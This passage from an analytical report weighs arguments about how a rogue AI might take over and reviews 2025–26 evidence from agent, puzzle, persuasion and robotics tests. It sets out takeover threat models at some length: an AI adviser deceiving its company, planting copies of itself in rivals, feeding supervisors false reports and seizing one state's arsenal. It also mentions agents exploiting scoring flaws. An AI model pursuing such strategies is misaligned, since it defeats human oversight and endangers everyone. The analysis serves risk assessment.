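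He gives the off switch too little weight when AI is first deployed and too much weight later. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that cutting the power to one known machine doesn't settle whether anyone detected the danger in time, whether other copies are running elsewhere, who has the authority to act, or whether hospitals and other essential services can manage without the system. These problems are much more manageable while one company is running its first copies in a few buildings, and they all get worse as AI spreads through the economy.

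### Lee's objection about factories

Lee follows Karnofsky's argument until the step from wealth to military power. In his essay on why he does not fear a takeover, Lee argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. He added that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. In his replies to readers of Understanding AI, he grants the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks what it would do next.

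Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Building a robot army also takes many skilled employees, who would work out what they were making, and some of them would report it. The AI could move to a deserted Pacific island, but it would have to build a port and an airport before the factories, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world might produce plenty of small arms, but a global war also takes heavy equipment.

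This argument is persuasive about an AI that builds an army in secret from nothing. A million workers is far below Karnofsky's estimate, but even 300 million minds would not make a building inspector less likely to investigate. The argument is less persuasive if the army already exists. Governments and arms companies build weapons openly, with permits and willing employees, and Karnofsky expects them to connect AI to large numbers of robots and weapons because it will be useful. Lee agrees that if people put AI in charge of everything, they will be in trouble if it turns against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, instead of trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

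The two views are closer than they look. They differ on whether an AI could acquire physical power for itself, but the more alarming possibility may be that people hand it over. One of Lee's readers observed that keeping people in charge of the physical world would be very expensive, because it means giving up much of what automation could earn. It is a political question whether governments would accept that cost while their rivals did not, and Lee concedes that people may lack the foresight and discipline.

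### Ordinary weapons and better strategy

An AI that planned much better than its opponents might defeat an army with only modest improvements in drones, robots and computer attacks. The Spanish conquered the Aztec Empire by understandable means. They fought battles and laid sieges, with setbacks along the way. They had gunpowder, steel and more resistance to disease, and the political balance that held the empire together was fragile.

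In a modern version, an AI company might come to rely on an adviser system that it did not fully understand. The system would supply a stream of improvements, persuade the company to keep the system secret and plant copies of itself inside competitors. A company that got nervous and switched off its adviser would fall behind. Several countries, seeking profit and fearing war, would fill their factories and armies with robots. By then the human supervisors might see only false reports, as technicians at Iran's enrichment plant did during the Stuxnet attack. This could take months or twenty years, since it depends on competition and not on a sudden jump in ability.

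At the end of such a story the AI controls an automated economy, so it could rule people, kill them or survive without them. Automating the economy is the hard part of surviving without people, and people do that work themselves, for money and security, before the AI reveals anything. This answers the objection that a rogue AI could not build robots unnoticed, but it means that even a story with no exotic technology involves many robots by the time anyone dies. The story also assumes that rival companies and countries keep competing when each would be safer if all of them stopped. A public failure or a defector with convincing evidence might lead them to stop.

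Lee draws the opposite lesson from European settlement in North America. He writes that Europeans displaced the people living there because they had brought cannons and muskets, not because they were more intelligent. Without modern tools, they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. He is right that equipment mattered more than intelligence. But an AI installed in an army would have equipment from the start, so the comparison applies to an AI that begins with only an internet connection.

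### The time that physical work takes

An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would still have to wait for steel to arrive and concrete to set. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Plants that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and it takes years to get a chip from design to manufacturing.

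A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a project takes *d* years of thinking and *p* years of physical work, and AI speeds up the thinking by a factor *s*, the total time is

*T = d/s + p*

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, four of them for design and paperwork and six for construction and testing. If AI made the design and paperwork a hundred times faster, the programme would still take 6.04 years. Making them a million times faster would save only about two more weeks. To go much faster, the AI would have to shorten the construction and testing, perhaps by finding a design that was easier to build or by running many tests at once.

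In Understanding AI, Lee says that a million AI systems running at a hundred times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation can't follow every atom, so engineers have to simplify, and only a physical test shows whether they simplified correctly. A supplier might also give the wrong specifications for a part. One of Lee's readers answered that engineers have enough data to get a new skyscraper design right the first time, without building prototypes to see if they fall down, and that an AI could learn from all the tests people have already run.

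Both examples are fair, but the calculations for a new skyscraper rest on a long record of earlier buildings, while a self-copying molecular factory has no such record. The skyscraper example therefore supports stories about ordinary weapons much better than it supports Yudkowsky's. The reader also made a good point that an AI could still run some tests, as long as it needs few enough to finish before people respond.

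More researchers may not help as much as Karnofsky supposes. The number of scientific articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, without a clear matching acceleration in scientific or economic progress. If institutions, instruments and data limit progress, hundreds of millions of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for them. But AI systems would also exchange ideas far faster than people do, and in many industries costs have fallen predictably as producers gained experience. The benefit of extra researchers probably varies by field, and is likely to be much larger in software than in nuclear engineering.

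Some of the necessary information is not online either. Lee points out that it is scattered in small pieces across organisations, and that some of it is tacit knowledge. He thinks an AI could persuade people to help, but not much faster than a person could. If several employees of one company received oddly specific questions from a stranger, the company would probably notice and tell them to stop answering.

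Gaining power over people would also take time. A government could freeze an AI's bank account. An AI that held territory might be safe from that, but other countries could blockade it. Heads of state with armies and nuclear weapons still struggle to impose their will on their neighbours, and an AI would have to work hard to become as powerful as one of them. If it ruled through a human front man, its followers would be partly loyal to that person.

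A patient AI could put up with all of this. One reader of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked why a machine that doesn't age would be in a hurry, and suggested that it might spend 50 years helping scientists develop the technology it wanted. But waiting is risky, because its owners might replace it with a newer model, another AI might act first, or someone might discover what it was doing. Slowness is therefore a good objection to the idea of a sudden takeover, but not to that of a gradual transfer of power. It has almost no bearing on whether an AI could do serious harm, since that can take as little as an hour.

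### Heninger's argument that killing everyone is suicide

Yudkowsky has compared losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger points out that this describes how people would lose but does not show that the AI would win. If it happened in something like today's society, the AI would probably not survive either.

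AI runs on electricity from power stations that people operate and repair, using many replacement parts that other people make. The graphics processors that run AI models last about 5 to 7 years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, which is spread over several countries and has only a few key firms at each step. Engineers hold much of the knowledge, which they learned through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed all these people would therefore lose the electricity and replacement hardware it needs to keep running.

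One of the four objections Heninger considers is that an AI could work out how to do everything itself. He agrees that it might, but it could not be confident without trying, and would otherwise be risking its whole future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a skilled trade.

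Another objection is that the AI could practise first. Heninger replies that people would detect this much more easily than deception about its goals, because a semiconductor plant is difficult to hide. He adds that people might ask an AI to test whether it could recreate itself, for example by designing spacecraft that copy themselves, and calls this request obviously dangerous.

The AI might instead enslave or persuade the engineers until it had learned their skills. Heninger thinks this is possible but harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, who are spread across the world. The remaining objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived. His argument is about an AI with long-term goals, which has to survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to kill everyone. But people do sometimes commit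 murder-suicide, and he thinks the AI version is still a problem worth considering.

A reader replied that Heninger had not considered the problem from the viewpoint of an AI that wanted to solve it, and so had overlooked obvious partial remedies. The reader thought an AI seeking power would clearly need people for some time, and that the interesting question was how long. The reader named no remedies, but some are easy to think of. For example, an AI that needed only a tenth of the world's AI chips could keep the rest switched off as spares. If each tenth lasted five years in use and unused chips did not deteriorate, the AI would have 50 years to learn how to make more. Electricity is harder to stockpile, but a few well-supplied sites with their own generators need much less maintenance than a national grid.

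A bigger weakness in Heninger's answer about practice is that it depends on people finding it suspicious when an AI makes chips or repairs the grid. Companies have good commercial reasons to automate both jobs. If they succeed, the AI will practice openly as part of its normal work, and nobody will be alarmed.

The argument applies only to an AI that kills everyone and then expects to keep operating. It does not rule out an AI that keeps people alive and controls them, and if anything it is a reason for an AI to prefer that.

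### Turchin's claim about robots

Turchin, whose view fits most of these arguments, thinks an AI without robots could kill everybody and itself, or become the sole ruling power by enslaving people. But to rule a world without people, it would need robotic infrastructure that works independently of them. He says nanotechnology would be the best kind, but ordinary machines could do the job.

To show this, he imagines a world in which neither nanotechnology nor a vastly superhuman intellect is possible. In his scenario, an AI first takes power in one country, for example by advising a politician who wins an election, by running an electronic system of government, or through a military coup. It then builds a large robotic economy there. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with existing types of weapons and kills most people.

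He doesn't expect anyone to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons directly, because nuclear forces are very cautious and would fear a hack. In his scenario, the AI gets the weapons by taking over the state that owns them. He argues that an AI that can capture one country might not capture all of them in the same way, because governments differ and it would be hard to do everything at the same time. A method that worked in North Korea might fail in the United States. The delay would let other AI systems take other countries.

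The middle step is the hardest to believe. In Turchin's account, it requires robots that build more robots, including humanoid ones to operate machinery designed for people, and the main difficulty is chip factories. He suggests that this step might take around a year. He also says that the robotic economy would have to grow to a size comparable with the whole world economy, and that it must stay hidden at first because other countries would attack it if they understood its purpose. To grow from a thousandth of that size in a year, it would have to double about ten times, or roughly once every five weeks. No industrial economy has grown nearly that fast, and Cotra and Lee disagree about whether machines that could even keep themselves going are nearly imminent or might never arrive.

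A slower version would be more technically plausible but harder to keep secret, because other governments would have years to notice the electricity use, the ore and the construction sites. They might not object, though, if their own factories were doing the same thing.

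## Tests of people and AI on computer-based work

Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be dangerous only if each could do roughly what a capable person does at a computer. Researchers test this by giving people and AI systems the same tasks, and the results depend heavily on the tasks chosen.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a skilled person would take to do the task, not how long the AI takes. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps.

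According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, although for some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length.

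If *t* is the length of a task and *p* is the chance that the agent completes it, the curve is

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (ln h − ln t)*

Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, because at *t = h* the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half. The slope *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon:

*h₈₀ = h · 4^(−1/β)*

With a slope of 1, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours. If the curve held that far, its 99 per cent horizon would be under ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, since measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

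A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50 per cent horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models had 50 per cent horizons of around 110 minutes and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reads the chart as showing a horizon of about 4 hours for the same model at 80 per cent success.

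METR published the Mythos Preview result with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures to fit the curve to, so one faulty task can change the result a lot. The Mythos Preview result is therefore better treated as a minimum than as an estimate.

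Even below that limit, equal proportional gains in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it has little effect on the growth since models passed 30 minutes, where the usual assumption fits fairly well.

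The bigger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people METR times are also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, says that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.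 In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Research work inside AI companies

OpenAI has measured its agents on its own researchers' work, which is closer to an ordinary job. In *Research acceleration*, their estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months.

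Agents' success varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Agents also handed in work that looked finished but contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

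METR's formula gives a sense of how far this is from a tidy test. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are taken as the middles of OpenAI's two ranges of task length, success rates of 46 and 35 per cent give a slope of about 0.66, a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He puts Google's figure at about nine minutes.

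How quickly success falls as tasks get longer is more informative than either horizon. When the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, Mythos Preview's horizon shrinks roughly fourfold on METR's tasks and eightfold on OpenAI's work. The agents seem to fail a fair number of short jobs for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an unclear request or missing background that everyone in the team knows.

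Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's chart for the newest models are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of that gap arises because METR's scale is based on skilled newcomers, who can take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the project. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave the estimate for OpenAI about three times too long. Nobody timed people on OpenAI's tasks, so both sides of the comparison contain guesses. Naam's objection is still a strong argument against reading a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work.

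AI has done worse at more open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions that human scientists had also worked on. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, though METR saw a similar pattern in evaluation design, with agents able to carry out a plan and experts faulting the results.

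According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that staff with access to its most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the overall speed-up would be close to that 1.9-fold figure, though the staff may also have overestimated their productivity. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop it, but human researchers were still in charge of the process.

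### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out an unfamiliar game. The games are abstract and turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public whom it had not selected for puzzle skill. People can solve all of the games, though this doesn't mean that every participant solved every one. ARC Prize's baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it.

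AI systems did very poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 test in the first half of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version and 99.9 per cent on another version.

The two versions use the same games but different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

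OpenAI had found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve all six levels of one game when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed, according to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the public ranking had got past the first level. Astra's main handicap on the standard test was memory. With its reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, far more than at maximum effort on the Standard one.

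The Standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to equal conditions for comparing Astra with people, since a human player doesn't forget her reasoning after every move.

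On that harness Astra also learned more quickly, using fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep their advantage in learning speed even after AI could solve the games. Astra wrote itself a shorthand for the objects and rules of each game and used it to plan its moves.

The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The scores are also a generation old. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

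### Persuasion

Many takeover stories involve an AI persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four experiments that compared AI with unusually strong human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the political experiments, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

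The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best performers could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
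| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

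Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to human speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

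This result partly supports Barak and Edelman's doubt that manipulation improves with intelligence, because the AI won by writing more, not by finding an argument that a champion debater would never think of. This may be little comfort, since nobody who wants to persuade people will slow the AI down. At least for writing, the result also counts against Lee's view that an AI could not persuade people much faster than a person could.

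The AI also persuaded people to donate money, though only small amounts. In the last experiment, it competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

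When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were volunteers in a paid survey who agreed to a long chat with a stranger, and AI might compare less well with an old friend or a trusted doctor. A short-lived effect could still be enough for a fraudster who needs a payment the same day, but an AI that needed millions of people to obey it for years would have to keep talking to them or use a stronger method than persuasion.

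### Predictions and results

The idea that AI does best where somebody can score an attempt quickly has held up well. It fits METR's results, in which models kept improving on software tasks but produced nothing useful on an evaluation-design task. But the name of an occupation isn't enough to predict how well AI will do in it. OpenAI's agents were worse at writing code to serve its models than at communication, even though programming was supposed to be the ideal case for AI. A small program can be judged by whether it passes its tests, but a change to a huge system that other people maintain can pass every test and still be a bad change.

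In 1951, Fitts and colleagues listed improvisation and inductive reasoning among the things people do better than machines. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly direct test of both, and people no longer have a secure advantage in games of that kind. AI systems had scored below 1 per cent, but this changed within the year, so the low scores were not evidence of a lasting human strength.

An AI has won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and AI systems put probabilities on events in the news. Luck affects who finishes first, so one win doesn't prove that the AI was the best forecaster, but it must at least have been a very good one. The win doesn't settle whether AI would have an advantage in strategy, because the questions resolve within months, and Barak and Edelman predicted that superior intelligence would stop helping only further ahead than that.

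None of these tests shows whether AI could carry out a project that lasts for months. If a project has 20 stages and an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one, it would complete them all about 1 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power 20). If it detected every failure and had three independent tries at each stage, its chance would rise to about 85 per cent. Success therefore depends heavily on whether agents detect their mistakes and whether trying again helps. The evidence on both is discouraging. OpenAI encountered faulty work that looked finished, and GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon however often it tried.

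Trying again is also much harder when someone is working to stop you. METR's agents get a fresh start on every run, the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game don't change because the player is winning, and nobody argued the other side to the people Hackenburg's AI was persuading. In a conflict, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then change the passwords, freeze the accounts or switch off the machine. They don't always manage this in time, as AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. But getting into a system is a different task from keeping control of it for months while its owners try to take it back.

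## Tests of AI with robots and in laboratories

METR's agents and the models that played ARC-AGI-3 worked entirely in software. An AI that moves real objects also has to judge distances, handle things that slip, and react in time, and it can't undo mistakes such as breaking a plate.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns pictures and a written instruction into robot movements. If the instruction is to put a plate on the stove, cameras send the VLA pictures of the kitchen, and it outputs a short sequence of commands for a robot arm. For one common research arm, each command is seven numbers, which set how far the gripper moves and turns and whether it opens or closes. Simpler software converts these into motor signals. After the arm moves, the cameras send new pictures and the VLA outputs the next sequence, and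 this repeats until the plate is on the stove. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe this as next-token prediction applied to control, meaning the model predicts the next movement much as a language model predicts the next piece of a word.

Longer jobs also need a plan. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Butter-Bench* that companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model to decide what to do next, such as fetching the plate before turning on the stove, and a VLA to carry out each step.

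One reason for splitting the work is speed. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay balanced, while a large language model produces one every few seconds, which is too slow to keep the robot from falling.

### Where the training data come from

A VLA needs recordings that match what a robot's cameras saw with how the robot moved. Hardly anyone made such recordings before robotics companies wanted them, whereas language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. People usually make the recordings by steering a robot by remote control, so an hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's. Perlo and colleagues call data a traditional bottleneck in robotics, though they note that shared public datasets have partly eased it.

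Developers therefore use other kinds of data as well. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes several ways of doing this. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind start with models already trained on pictures and text. 1X starts with a model that generates video, and Skild AI trains on huge numbers of simulated robots. Simulated practice is cheap, but a simulated towel doesn't fold quite like a real one, and models trained in simulation often behave differently on a real robot.

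This general training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model trained this way with models trained for single tasks, across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The general model did at least as well on nearly every task. For the hardest tasks, developers still add training on the task itself. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks in one set of demonstrations.

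Recordings of people may turn out to be the most useful substitute for robot data. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports results that Figure published in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained, and finished the whole job in 56 per cent of trials. A model with the same task training, but without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, did so in 9 per cent. If others can reproduce the company's results, the shortage of robot data is a smaller obstacle than it looked, because there are far more people than robots to record.

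### Demonstrations and success rates

A video of a robot folding a shirt shows only that the robot folded that shirt once. The company may have filmed twenty attempts, or trained the robot on that shirt. Rivière and Denain looked instead for how often robots succeed, how long they take, and whether they can do a task with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places ("transfer"). The table shows some of the rates they collected, along with Figure's home trials.

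| Task | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Commercial use in a space arranged around the robot; estimate based on interviews with roboticists |
| Turning and moving parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% | One hour of unedited video from Figure |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | ByteDance's robot, with no demonstration on other shoes |
| Tidying, folding towels and making beds | 56% | Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes |
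| A set of "Olympic" tasks, such as unlocking a door with a key | About 52% | Physical Intelligence's robot |

A robot with a 95 per cent success rate fails 50 times in 1,000 items, often enough that somebody has to stand next to it, while one with a 99.9 per cent rate fails only once.

Harder assembly work doesn't have a success rate yet. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain classified building IKEA furniture as early research because the closest demonstration was a robot that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

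Robots were also slow, typically taking 3 to 10 times as long as people. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, but that is true only at the fast end of that range. In 20 hours, a robot that takes three times as long as a person does 6.7 hours of a person's work, nearly a full shift, while one that takes ten times as long does two hours.

They consider transfer the main bottleneck. A warehouse can stay the same for years, so a robot that works only in that warehouse is still worth buying, but a home or a building site changes constantly. In early 2026 the clearest exceptions were folding laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's models could do in homes and with objects they had not encountered.

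Contests give every team the same tasks, so no company can choose what to film. The BEHAVIOR challenge, which researchers at Stanford ran in 2025, set 50 household tasks in simulation. The winning team earned about 26 per cent of the available credit, including credit for partly completed tasks. RoboArena ranks general-purpose control models by their real-world performance. The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026) reports that in June the start-up's Spirit v1.6 led with 1,924 points, ahead of an Nvidia model with 1,881. Nvidia, which helped create the benchmark, had no obvious reason to favour a competitor's model. But the ranking only compares models with each other, so the leader could still be failing most of the time.

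### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects today's approach to training humanoid robots to fail at skilled handwork. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that humanoid companies rely heavily on video of people doing tasks, which doesn't record what the hands feel. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person tried to light a match after researchers numbed their fingertips. The person could still see the match and move their fingers, but they fumbled and took about four times as long.

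He also argues more generally that learning from enormous datasets worked for speech and images after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record sound and pictures, and that nobody has done the same for touch. Even a million hours of video of people using screwdrivers would lack the touch information people use to notice that a screw has started to slip.

A robot may not need to feel things the way people do. A camera close to the gripper can see an object tilt or bend, and how hard a motor is working gives some idea of how hard the robot is pushing. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door with a key, a task that the person who set the challenge had called extremely hard, especially without force sensing. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs with 99 per cent reliability at human speed.

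These examples show that other information can replace touch for a particular lock or connector. Brooks's claim is about hands that can deal with whatever they encounter, and nobody showed the key-turning robot opening a different door. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes are better evidence against him, since recordings of people accounted for most of the improvement. But a towel doesn't jam or snap if a robot grips it slightly wrong. The evidence against him would be much stronger if a robot trained this way could handle screws, plugs and keys it hadn't encountered before.

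A robotics expert told Scientific American that home robots had once seemed at least 15 years away but now seemed at least six years away, because useful demonstrations in human spaces came much sooner than expected. The expert prefers arms on a wheeled base to a full humanoid, because a humanoid that starts to fall has to throw a leg forward fast enough to hurt someone.

### Language models in charge of robots

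Butter-Bench tests the planning model without a VLA. Sharrock and colleagues at the AI-testing company Andon Labs used a small wheeled robot with no arms, so a model needed only simple commands such as driving forward, taking a photograph or going to a point on a map. All six tasks related to delivering butter. Three people also did the tasks, steering the robot through a web page. They had the same tools as the models and didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

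The people succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 40 per cent of the time. In one task, the person waiting for the butter had moved, and the robot was supposed to notice and ask where they were. People did this every time, but no model ever did. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove the robot away six seconds later. Separately, a model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, and drove it over the edge.

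The sample is small, with only three people and five attempts by each model at each task, but the gap is too big to be due to chance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be much better.

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little robotics experience split into two teams and tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Neither team managed to program the dog to bring the ball back by itself.

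Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved Claude's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the team that had not. These tasks were largely programming, such as getting data from the robot dog's sensors. Claude failed to fetch the ball. It could get the dog behind the ball but then knocked the ball around with too little control, whereas people using a handheld controller had learned to nudge it back.

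How much a language model can do with a robot depends heavily on which controls it gets. Berman and colleagues tested this mostly in simulation, pausing it while the models were thinking. When the models directed a robot arm's movements themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks. When a VLA proposed the movements and the language model could accept, change or replace them, every model did far better. But the VLA did better still on its own, because the language models overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that the VLA couldn't do at all, the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a significant share.

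The models' main weakness seemed to be keeping track of where things were. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor that named the object at any point they selected in the camera image and reported its distance. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. Letting the models reason for longer mostly made little difference. With a real robot dog, every model failed to complete one loop of an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast charged at a glass door after seeing its target reflected there.

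Tests with a flying robot showed a similar weakness. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs divided the job of finding and following a person in an office into five parts. It compared 15 models with programs that its staff had written with the help of AI. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those programs on four parts in its best runs, but on only three in its average run. It reached only about 47 per cent of their level at turning video into a 3D map. In a real flight it followed a person more closely than the staff's program did, but it also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

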